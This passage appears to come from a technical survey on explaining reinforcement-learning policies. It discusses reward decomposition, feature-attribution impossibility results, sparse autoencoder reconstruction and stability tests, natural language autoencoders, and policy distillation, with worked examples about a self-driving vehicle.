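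Only the group with both maps and bars scored significantly higher than the group with no explanation (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, participants who had seen bars scored higher than those who had not (p = 0.012), and the evidence for a difference with maps was weaker (p = 0.086). Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. At one decision point, everyone who had seen only the bars predicted wrongly. At three others, the group with both displays was the least accurate and the group with no explanation was the most accurate.

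The bars also showed large penalties for damaging friendly forts, even for actions that attacked enemies. These penalties made little sense, because the trained agent seemed never to attack a friend if it had any other option. The researchers traced them to training with Sarsa, during which the agent had sometimes attacked friends at random. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent seemed "paranoid" about damaging friends.

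The researchers had described their explanations as sound because they had not simplified them. The bars did show the agent's real estimates, but those estimates were wrong as forecasts of what the trained agent would do. The study measured how well people understood the agent, not whether the parts were correct. Still, its eight participants show that a decomposition can expose an error that a single Q-value would hide.

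### The designer chooses the split

Even if every part refers to the right policy, the sum does not determine the parts. Moving 2 between braking's progress and collision entries left its total unchanged, and the same works for any function g(s, a):

(c₁ + g) + (c₂ − g) + c₃ + … = c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …

With n parts, n − 1 of them can be any functions at all, as long as the last one makes up the difference.

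Requiring each part to be the correct Q-value of a reward type does not remove this freedom, because a designer can move amounts between the reward types themselves. In the example, staying in the fast lane earns 4 for progress and −4 for collisions. Another designer might count only safe progress and record both entries as 0. The total reward at each step would not change, and neither would the policy, but the explanation would:

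| Brake minus turn | Progress | Collisions | Comfort | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward types | −2 | +3 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Progress counted only if safe | 0 | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

Braking sacrifices progress for safety in the original split but sacrifices no progress in the other. Both rows contain correct Q-values for their own reward types. The designer chooses the split, and a network that learns only from the total reward would receive the same training data either way, so nothing inside it could show which split is right.

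Software can choose how to split the reward, but its split is still one of many possible. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model reads the reward function's code, selects components as meaningful, and rewrites the code to report them separately. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) learns a split in which pursuing one part of the reward does not also collect another. This criterion is precise, but the resulting parts may be of no use to someone who cares about safety.

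Once the reward types are fixed, the entries can be tested, and some errors are obvious because a value has the wrong sign. In Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft, Juozapaitis and colleagues found huge positive values for reward types that could only be negative, such as the penalty for high speed. They traced the error to the optimiser used in training and doubted that anyone would have noticed it without the decomposition.

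A more general test is to run the policy, add up the discounted rewards of each type and compare the totals with the estimates. MacGlashan and colleagues did this for the same game and found that the estimates for the landing reward stopped changing after touchdown, even though the reward was getting closer in time. The simulator did not give this reward until many steps after touchdown, during which the agent's observations did not change. When they added an input that recorded how long the craft had been still, the correlation between estimated and actual landing returns over the last 25 steps rose from 0.52 to 0.996.

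### Retrained agents and separate policy networks

The designer has to split the reward before training, so explaining an existing network this way normally requires training a new one. The explanation then describes the new network, whose policy may behave differently from the original. When MacGlashan and colleagues added a plain version of the split to a standard training algorithm, performance over eight control tasks fell significantly, and it recovered only after they made two further changes to the training.

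Ruggeri and colleagues learn the parts afterwards for a fixed policy, which avoids retraining it. By the proof above, the correct parts add up to the policy's true Q-value, but not necessarily to the original network's scores.

The gap is widest when those scores do not estimate a return. In actor-critic methods, one network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates Q-values. The critic's estimates guide changes to the actor during training, but the trained actor chooses actions without using the critic. A decomposition can therefore sum exactly to the critic's Q-value without decomposing anything the actor computes. MacGlashan and colleagues note that the connection between the two is even weaker if the actor learns from the returns it received instead of from the critic's Q-values.

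A large part of the critic's estimate may also have little to do with the choice. Suppose progress contributes about 50 to the Q-value however hard the vehicle brakes, while the collision part rises from −4 to 0 as braking gets harder. Progress is the larger number, but only collisions favour one braking force over another. For continuous actions like this, MacGlashan and colleagues measure a part's influence by how much the direction of improvement would change without it:

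influence of part i = λ ‖ ∇ₐQ − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ ‖,

where λ is a step size, Q₋ᵢ is the sum without part i, and ∇ₐ is the slope as the action changes. Since Q − Q₋ᵢ is just part i, its influence is proportional to its own slope at the chosen action. In Lunar Lander, the parts with lasting influence included the rewards for position, angle and speed, which designers add to guide learning. Juozapaitis and colleagues, who used a different training method, also found that such guiding rewards dominated decisions near the landing pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most.

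### What a value leaves out about the future

Reward types are one way to divide a Q-value. Another is to ask which future states it anticipates. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that nobody can recover these states from an ordinary trained agent. Their example is a chain of two decisions. From the start, the agent moves to an upper or a lower state and receives nothing. From the upper state, going up pays 2 and going down pays 1. From the lower state, going down pays 2 and going up pays 1. With no discounting, the Q-values are:

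| State | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 |
| Upper | 2 | 1 |
| Lower | 1 | 2 |

The argument has three premises:

- After training, the agent retains its Q-values but no record of the experiences behind them.
- Two routes with different outcomes, up–up and down–down, both have the highest possible value of 2.
- An explanation of the expected outcome has to identify the route.

The value of the start, 2, does not show which route the agent will take. Yau and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations of this kind are impossible when several policies are optimal.

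The example supports a narrower conclusion, because someone who has the whole table and knows where each action leads can work out most of the answer. If the agent first goes up, it will go up again, since 2 is more than 1. Only the first move is a tie, and the agent's tie-breaking rule settles it. The same person can also work out how the future would differ after the other first move, a question Yau and colleagues consider unanswerable.

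The whole table is not enough for someone who doesn't know where the actions lead. Going up from the start has a value of 2 and gives no immediate reward, so it must lead to a state with a best value of 2. Both the upper and the lower state fit. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) examines when Q-values determine how the environment works, and finds that training on sufficiently diverse rewards implicitly encodes this. In the chain, one extra task that gave a reward of 3 for going up twice and nothing otherwise would be enough. The upper state would then have a value of 3 and the lower state 0, so a value of 3 for going up from the start would show that this move leads to the upper state.

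Yau and colleagues want to know which futures went into the agent's estimates, since these can differ from the real ones. They trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past games, and it stopped drawing cards too early because its estimates gave too much weight to going bust. Simulating future games would show the agent stopping early, but not the mistaken expectation behind it.

Their remedy is to record the expected states during training. Alongside each Q-value, the agent keeps a belief map, H(s, a), which lists how often it expects to reach each later state and take each action there, with later visits discounted. After each step, the agent updates both:

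Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a*) − Q(s, a) ]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a*) − H(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, a* is the action with the highest Q-value in s′, α sets the size of the update, and 1(s, a) is a map with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 elsewhere. The two updates have the same form, except that one adds the reward and the other adds the visit that produced it. If both tables start at zero, multiplying every expected visit by its reward and summing gives exactly the Q-value. The equality holds at the start, and each update preserves it.

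In the chain, the map for going up first contains a visit to the upper state followed by another move up. The map for going down first contains a visit to the lower state followed by another move down. Both give 1 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2, so different maps can have the same value. Swapping the two maps would still give 2 for both, so the evidence that a map is correct is how the agent recorded it, not the exact sum.

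The guarantee fails for neural networks because they start from random values, not zeros. Yau and colleagues trained a second network to estimate the maps for a pole-balancing task and a taxi game. The results looked sensible, but the researchers warn that such maps could attribute the wrong expectation to an agent. They also consider the method best suited to small problems, since a full map needs an entry for every state and action.

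### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a planner

Some explanations split a policy into its goal and how well it pursues that goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies this split for people, whose preferences an AI system might try to learn from their behaviour. The paper describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

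Their first argument assumes that the observer knows the policy π and the environment perfectly but has no other evidence. It also assumes that the planner could be any function, because people deviate from rationality in systematic ways. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function, since one possible planner produces π whatever the reward.

An obvious reply is to prefer the simplest pair, and their main result is that this does not help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Three absurd pairs are very simple in this sense:

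- A planner that always produces π, with a reward of zero for everything.
- A planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.
- A planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.

The last of these would describe the vehicle as braking because it seeks the lowest reward and braking earns −1. A program for any of the three needs only π and a few more instructions. A program for any pair that fits can also produce π by applying the planner to the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. The absurd pairs are therefore at most a small constant more complex than the simplest pair that fits.

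A similar argument applies to a sensible planner-reward pair and its opposite. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish someone who competently pursues a goal from someone who pursues the opposite goal and consistently gets it wrong.

These proofs assume a programming language in which the necessary operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that an artificial language could represent the right pair with a single symbol. They also conjecture that sensible accounts of people are more complex than absurd ones, because sensible accounts have to specify the form and strength of many biases.

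The proofs apply to any deterministic policy, including a trained network's, but the conjecture may not. If the training reward and the learning algorithm are both short programs, the pair an engineer would call correct could be as simple as the absurd ones, so simplicity would not distinguish them. Training records, which the first premise excludes as evidence, can distinguish them by showing which reward the engineers used, though not how well the resulting policy pursues it. Without such records, Armstrong and Mindermann think the observer needs assumptions about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

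### Attributions that add up and still mislead

Exactness is also a selling point of many methods that divide a score among input features. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some of these methods can be useless for predicting how a model responds to changes. Their theorem has four premises:

- The attribution is complete: the contributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over a set of reference inputs, called the baseline.
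- The attribution is linear: if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's contribution depends only on its own function and its own baseline values.
- The baseline includes values of the feature outside the range of changes in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include any of the behaviours in question within that range, with freely varying behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

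A user then sees the attribution for one input and has to decide between two hypotheses about the model, such as whether a higher value of the feature raises or lowers the output. For each hypothesis, the worst-case model is the one for which the user is least often correct. Under these premises, the user's rates of correct answers for the two worst-case models add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin (0.5 + 0.5).

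A score with a single feature shows why. Suppose the braking score depends only on speed and is 4 at the current speed of 20 and 1 at the baseline speed of 10. Completeness requires speed's contribution to be 4 − 1 = 3. In one network, the score rises steadily by 0.3 per unit of speed. In another, it climbs to 5 at 18 and then falls, passing through 4 at 20. Speed contributes +3 in both networks, but going slightly faster raises the braking score in the first and lowers it in the second. When a model adds up separate functions, one for each feature, linearity means the same reasoning applies to each feature.

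The theorem concerns the worst case, so a method could still do well on typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on prediction models, not policies, using five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method to judge whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another complete and linear method, performed close to guessing in almost all cases. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, such as its slope, did much better on some tabular datasets but not on images. For small enough changes, the slope provably shows whether the output is sensitive to the feature.

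The theorem does not cover every exact decomposition. It does not apply to reward decomposition, because reward types are not input features. It also does not apply to the version of Shapley values that assigned half of the turn to the road sign's distance. That version is not linear, since the policy depended only on the arrow and a linear attribution would have given the distance zero. The version that fills in missing features independently is linear, and the theorem covers it when the features are continuous. Falling outside the theorem does not show that a method predicts responses well.

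Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then asking the model directly. To find out whether a higher speed would make the vehicle brake, an engineer can run the network at several higher speeds and look at the scores. For sensitivity to a single feature, they sample n changed values at random and report a dependence if the output changes for any of them. This never raises a false alarm. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, the test detects a change of at least ε within a range δ with probability

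1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs of the model give about a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of detecting the dependence. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features and the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90 per cent requires roughly 20,000 runs.

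## Reconstruction of scores and internal activations

When the parts of a decomposition do not add up exactly, the first step is to measure how much is left over. If the components are reward types or training cases, researchers add up the contributions and compare the total with the network's action scores. For internal features, they rebuild the activations of one layer and can then feed these back into the network to see what it does.

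### Measuring the leftover

For scores, the usual measure is R²:

R² = 1 − Σ (score − rebuilt score)² / Σ (score − mean score)²

A perfect match gives 1, and rebuilding every score as the mean gives 0. Explained variance is the same measure for vectors such as a layer's activations. If x is the original vector, x̂ the rebuilt one and E the average over inputs,

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − mean of x‖².

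Papers use slightly different formulas. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), which tests decompositions of a model that plays Othello, uses the variance of the error in the numerator, so an error that is the same for every input does not affect the result.

Both measures compare the error with the total variation, and most of that variation may have nothing to do with the choice of action. Suppose the vehicle's network gives low scores behind the slow truck and much higher ones on an open road:

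| | Keep speed | Brake | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the truck, network | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Behind the truck, rebuilt | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Open road, network | 23.0 | 20.0 | 21.0 |
| Open road, rebuilt | 23.0 | 20.0 | 21.0 |

The squared errors sum to 0.32 and the squared deviations from the mean to 482.2, so R² is 0.9993. But behind the truck, the rebuilt score is highest for turning, while the network brakes. For the difference between the braking and turning scores, R² is 0.43. Adding 1 to every rebuilt score would lower R² to 0.988 without changing any action. For a policy, it makes more sense to calculate R² on the differences between action scores.

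### Sparse autoencoders

Rebuilding activations requires a set of features to build them from, and the most common way to get one is to train a sparse autoencoder. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation vector x into a code z, a longer list of numbers that are almost all zero:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

Training sets W and b, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in the code belongs to one feature, and each feature has a direction d, also learned. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each direction by its number and adds up the results:

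x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b′

The set of directions is called a dictionary. Training adjusts both halves on many recorded activations to reduce a loss, in its simplest form

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + β(z₁ + … + zₘ).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second pushes most numbers in the code towards zero. A design called TopK has no such penalty and instead keeps only the k largest numbers in each code.

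A low loss does not show which features are right. For example, given the directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (1.1, 0.8) equals both 0.5d₁ + 1.0d₃ and 1.1d₁ + 0.8d₂. Both decompositions are exact and use two features, so TopK allows either. The penalty is lower for the first, because its code sums to 1.5 instead of 1.9, but the network may still be using the second.

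The shape-sorting policy that Tan and colleagues studied is a six-layer transformer that passes vectors of 256 numbers between its layers. It chooses a move in three steps, picking two coordinates on the board and then a bucket, and they trained their autoencoder on the vectors from these steps. Their loss had a third term,

0.1 × ‖G(z) − action scores‖²,

where G is a linear map from the code to the policy's action scores, trained along with the autoencoder. They then tested the features on 10,000 held-out decisions. For a concept such as "chose bucket 2", they selected every feature that was right at least 80 per cent of the time when active, and counted how many decisions with that concept activated at least one of them. On average, the share was 100 per cent for the four buckets and 79 per cent for the four shapes.

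The result for buckets is weaker than it looks because the test partly repeats the training objective. The third term trained the code to predict the policy's output, which includes the chosen bucket. Holding out decisions guards against memorisation but does not remove this overlap. The selected features were also active on many other decisions, and when any feature in a bucket's group was active, the policy had chosen that bucket only 51 per cent of the time. A more independent check would feed x̂ through the policy's own remaining layers instead of G, an extra map that the policy never uses.

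### From internal error to output error

There is a good argument for caring about reconstruction error, which Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, set out in general form. Split the network at the layer of interest, and let g be the part that turns its activations into the output. Assume that g is Lipschitz with constant L, which means that moving the activations by some distance moves the output by at most L times that distance. Then for every input

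‖g(x) − g(x̂)‖ ≤ L‖x − x̂‖.

Squaring both sides, averaging over inputs and taking the square root gives

output error ≤ L × reconstruction error,

with both errors measured as root mean squares. An exact reconstruction therefore preserves the output exactly. If the decoder and g are also linear, apart from a constant, the features' contributions add up exactly to the output that the rebuilt activations produce. Their sum then differs from the original output by no more than the same bound.

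The bound is only useful if L is small. For a stack of layers, the guaranteed constant is the product of the layers' constants, so ten layers that can each double a distance give a guaranteed constant of 1,024.

Even when L is small, the bound limits only an average, which can hide a rare but decisive component. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first describes the traffic and is +1 or −1 equally often. The second is 1 in the one state in 1,000 where an ambulance is approaching from behind, and 0 otherwise. The score for braking minus the score for turning is 0.5 − 2 × (second activation), so the vehicle normally brakes but turns to pull over for an ambulance.

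A reconstruction that copies the first activation and always sets the second to 0 has a mean squared error of 0.001. The total variance is about 1.001, so the reconstruction explains 99.9 per cent of it. With L = 2, the bound limits the root mean square output error to 2 × √0.001 ≈ 0.063, well below the usual margin of 0.5. The actual root mean square error is also 0.063, because the output error is 2 in one state in 1,000 and 0 in the rest. But whenever there is an ambulance, the reconstructed difference is +0.5 instead of −1.5, so the vehicle brakes in front of the ambulance.

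Robot policies provide a direct test. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, worked with OpenVLA and π0.5, two policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. While a simulated robot carried out its tasks, they replaced the activations of one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction at every step:

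| Policy and layer | Explained variance | Success, original | Success, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 0.911 | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 0.999 | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 0.998 | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 0.995 | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5, image and language part (four layers) | 0.963–0.996 | 96.8% | 95.8–97.8% |
| π0.5, action part (four layers) | 0.959–0.997 | 96.4% | 95.8–97.2% |

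An explained variance of 0.999 was not enough to preserve OpenVLA's performance, while 0.959 was enough for π0.5. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to how the policies produce actions. OpenVLA writes each movement as seven symbols, each standing for one of 256 intervals, so a small internal error can shift a symbol to a different interval. These errors build up from step to step. In most failed runs the arm almost stopped moving, so the camera image stayed the same and nothing prompted the policy to resume moving. π0.5 outputs continuous movements, which a small error changes only slightly.

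A reconstruction of the activations can also improve while the score computed from it gets worse. Suppose the score is a₁ − a₂. A reconstruction that is 0.3 too high on both activations has a squared error of 0.18 but gives the exact score. One that is 0.2 too high on a₁ alone has a squared error of 0.04, but its score is off by 0.2. This is consistent with the Lipschitz bound, which limits the size of the output error but does not determine which of two reconstructions has the smaller output error.

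Hoshi, Miyashita and Deguchi (2026), in *Counterexamples to Local Reconstruction Gain as a Proxy for Final Fidelity*, found cases in language models where reconstructing one layer's output more accurately made the final output less faithful. Their models save computation by reading only a few earlier tokens exactly at each layer, and an add-on estimates what the other tokens would have contributed. They switched on the estimate in one layer at a time and tested 36 combinations of model, layer, task and estimator. In 26 of these, the layer's output moved closer to that of the full computation. In five of those 26, the final word probabilities moved further from those of the full computation, and two of the five results remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

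They measured these two cases again directly. The squared error at the layer fell by about 38 and 10 per cent respectively, while the divergence of the final output from the full model rose by about 4.6 and 0.9 per cent. On 50 new requests, the error again fell and the divergence again rose, although in one case the fall in error became uncertain under other ways of averaging it. Replacing the estimate with the layer's exact output reduced the final divergence, so the approximation was at fault. These estimators are not sparse autoencoders, and it was uncommon for the error to fall while the divergence rose, but two cases are enough to refute the assumption that a better local reconstruction always improves the final output.

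### Good reconstructions with the wrong features

A reconstruction that preserves the output may still use features that the network does not. Checking this requires data whose true features are known, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated synthetic data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each sample by summing about 20 of them at random strengths. They then trained four types of autoencoder to reconstruct the data, each with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time. TopK limits the number of active features for each input, BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.

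They measured recovery by comparing each true direction with the nearest learned one, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. When all true features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 true directions with a similarity above 0.8.

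In a more realistic version, the most common feature appeared in about 6 samples in 100 and the rarest in about 3 in a million. All four designs now explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three only 7 to 9 per cent. The recovered features were almost all the most frequent ones. As in the ambulance example, this is because a rarely active feature adds little to the average error, so representing it reduces that error only slightly.

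The average best similarity can be low even when the reconstruction is better than 71 per cent. On a second synthetic benchmark, in which features are correlated as they probably are in real networks, BatchTopK explained 89 per cent of the variance with an average best similarity of only 0.49. TopK again did best, explaining 95 per cent of the variance with an average best similarity of 0.83.

### Random baselines

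Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues tested whether fully trained dictionaries do better than three partly random baselines. In the first, the feature directions are random and fixed, and training changes only the encoder. In the second, training can also move the directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. In the third, the encoder's weights are random and fixed, and training sets only the thresholds and the decoder, so the random weights largely determine when each feature is active.

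They compared these with fully trained autoencoders on four kinds of test. Besides explained variance, they measured:

- Interpretability: one language model describes a feature from texts that activate it, and another uses the description to predict which of 100 texts will activate it.
- Probing: a classifier tries to detect a concept, such as a person's profession, from a single feature.
- Editing: the researchers transfer feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check that the model now places Paris in Japan but still has its people speaking French.

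For BatchTopK on a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, the averages over three runs were:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The version kept near a random start scored 0.88 on interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these tests do not guarantee that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not of autoencoders in general, and recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design.

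Their own statistics weaken the result. Across three layers in two language models, the fully trained versions were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With a random encoder, only about 30 per cent of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

The baseline that came closest is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction learned from the data, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a direction kept at 0.8 similarity to its starting point has almost no chance of also reaching 0.8 similarity to any given feature. However, a similarity of 0.6 may be enough to label a feature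 or edit with it. Fully random directions are a stricter baseline, and they scored far below the trained version on editing in this layer.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested five features per concept, since autoencoders might capture concepts through groups of features and testing one at a time would then be unfair. The best random baseline was still only 3 to 8 per cent behind the fully trained autoencoders. The researchers add that people label and edit features one at a time, which only works if individual features are meaningful.

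Some of the tests are unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the suite that includes the probing and editing tests, running each test five times on one unchanged autoencoder. Single-feature probing scores varied so much that two single runs must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. The gap between trained and random directions in the table is 0.03, so a single pair of runs could not have established it. The editing score was much steadier, with a threshold of 0.004.

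Chanin also followed autoencoders through training with two other tests, which delete the features most closely tied to a concept and measure the effect on classifiers. When the tests deleted 500 features, their scores worsened as training went on, and he advises against using either. When he compared four variants of one design, only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished them, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Reconstruction is thus the most repeatable measure, but in the synthetic data it gave little indication of whether the features were right.

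A feature with a high interpretability score can also miss many of the inputs it should respond to. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a feature, then checked whether the new texts activated it too. Of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer. A feature labelled "truck ahead" might therefore be active only for trucks and still miss many of them. Average sensitivity, the share of new texts that activate a feature, fell as dictionaries grew, although larger dictionaries usually reconstruct activations better.

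### Dictionaries that differ between runs

If an autoencoder finds the network's real features, retraining it from a different random start should find the same ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same activations from the language model GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a direction with a similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Most features appeared in either nearly every run or almost none.

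Counts like this depend on the matching rule. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also uses a stricter rule that requires both the encoder and decoder vectors to match.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the unstable features are not just noise. Individual features rarely reappeared in other runs, but together they covered much the same region of activation space each time, just as different pairs of axes can span the same plane. The unstable features also mattered less than the stable ones. Deleting them barely changed the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers deleted four times as many. They chose that ratio because unstable features are active less often, on 0.18 per cent of tokens against 0.44 per cent for stable features. In a policy, a rarely active feature with a small average effect could still matter in the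 few cases where it is active, such as when an ambulance appears.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, also based partly on GPT-2. They ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they deleted each one. In five language models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features, depending on the model, had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

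They trace this to a single direction that carries most of the variance, up to 99.9 per cent, in the middle layers of many language models. TopK training can rebuild that direction in many ways. If the direction is (1, 0, 0), one run might combine (0.6, 0.8, 0) with (0.6, −0.8, 0), and another (0.6, 0, 0.8) with (0.6, 0, −0.8). Both pairs rebuild it exactly, yet the similarity between features from different pairs is at most 0.36. Deleting one feature from a pair leaves the other's 0.8 uncancelled, which damages the model and makes the deleted feature look important. In four models, removing only the feature's component perpendicular to the direction, the 0.8 in this example, reproduced 88 to 100 per cent of the damage.

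The two findings are compatible because the problem affects only the very top of the ranking, which is where people look for an explanation. Across all features, Delisle and Tan found a weak positive correlation between importance and reappearance.

The dominant direction also inflates explained variance. If it has a share w of the variance and the autoencoder rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

unexplained share of the rest ≈ overall unexplained share / (1 − w).

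For the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96 per cent of the variance overall but left 33 per cent of the rest unexplained.

Delisle and Tan's remedy was to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features that reappeared rose from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. Penalising the size of the code in TopK worked about as well on GPT-2, raising the share from 6 to 95 per cent.

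### Descriptions that rebuild an activation

Reconstruction tests the features' numerical values, but not whether their names are accurate. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder seems to close this gap by encoding activations as English text. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a short description, another copy turns the description back into an activation, and training rewards both copies when the result closely matches the original. For three Claude models, the reconstructions explained about 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

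Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that an accurate reconstruction does not make the description true. The second model only has to identify which activation the text refers to. Suppose the first model wrote "the driver is in a hurry" whenever a truck was within 40 metres. The second could learn to pair that sentence with the right activation and reconstruct it very accurately, even though the sentence is false and doesn't mention a truck.

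The method has some protection against this. Before joint training, both copies learn from written summaries of the text that precedes each activation, and a penalty keeps later descriptions close to the style of those summaries. Šekrst and Geld reply that these steps make the descriptions fluent but do not check whether they are accurate.

Editing the descriptions provides better evidence. When a description of a half-finished couplet mentioned an intention to end on "rabbit", the developers changed the word to "mouse", reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such results show a causal connection between the state and the output, but deny that they establish what the state is, because a belief, a stored instruction and a tendency towards a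 certain output could all respond in the same way. Their objection is strongest against claims about beliefs. It is weaker when a description predicts only which word comes next, because the edit tests that prediction directly.

### What carries over to policies

The mathematical points apply to any network: rare components can disappear in an average, several sets of features can rebuild the same activation, and a false label can still identify a state. The figures on random baselines and on differences between runs come from language models and may differ for policies.

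*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* reports more encouraging evidence for OpenVLA and π0.5, although one would most expect the same problems in these policies because they contain large language models. The researchers gave a feature a name, such as "gripper closing next", only if the name was correct at least 90 per cent of the time when the feature was active, and then tested the names on new episodes. On OpenVLA, many names remained accurate on the new episodes, while single neurons, random directions and a dictionary trained on an untrained copy of the policy produced no valid names. The advantage was smaller on the other policies, where single coordinates of the part that generates actions already tracked some movements.

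This does not fully answer Korznikov and colleagues, because none of these baselines was a partly random autoencoder trained on the real policy, the kind of baseline that came close in language models.

Two OpenVLA dictionaries trained from different random starts shared 81 to 83 per cent of their named features. This high figure excludes features that failed the naming test, which may well be less stable. The stability may also come partly from the design of the autoencoder, because the training loss included a penalty on the size of the code. In Delisle and Tan's language models, simple autoencoders with such a penalty shared 95 to 100 per cent of their top 50 features between runs. Jin and colleagues used BatchTopK for the same policy, and the robot results here do not show how stable BatchTopK features would be.

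Reconstruction errors carry an extra risk in policies, because each wrong action changes what the network sees next. But policies are easier to check, since a game or simulator records the true state at every step. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) uses this by training autoencoders on models of chess and Othello, where the board position provides known properties to look for among the features.

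## Agreement on actions between a policy and its imitation

Action agreement is the share of states in which a policy and its imitation choose the same action. Researchers mostly measure it for surrogates, and many papers call it fidelity. Measuring it requires only the action that the network chose in each state, not its scores or activations, so researchers can do so even for a policy whose internals they cannot see. If actions are continuous, two models almost never choose exactly the same one, so researchers usually measure the mean squared difference between their actions instead.

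### How a surrogate learns from a policy

Fitting a surrogate to a trained policy is called policy distillation. The simplest version fits the surrogate to the policy's recorded states and actions, as Qian and colleagues did for two Atari games and LunarLander, using three kinds of surrogate. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the features. Logistic regression computes a linear score for each action and picks the highest. Linear regression predicts the action's number and rounds it, which makes little sense when the numbers are only labels. In LunarLander, 0 means doing nothing, 1 firing the left engine and 2 firing the main engine, so linear regression predicts firing the left engine for a state halfway between doing nothing and firing the main engine.

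An explanation can have a readable form and still be hard to understand. For the Atari games, the surrogates used 16 numbers that a neural network had computed from the screen, so a rule such as "feature 13 is at most 0.81" has no obvious meaning. Qian and colleagues also cut the printed trees to three levels, but the agreement and return they reported are for the full trees.

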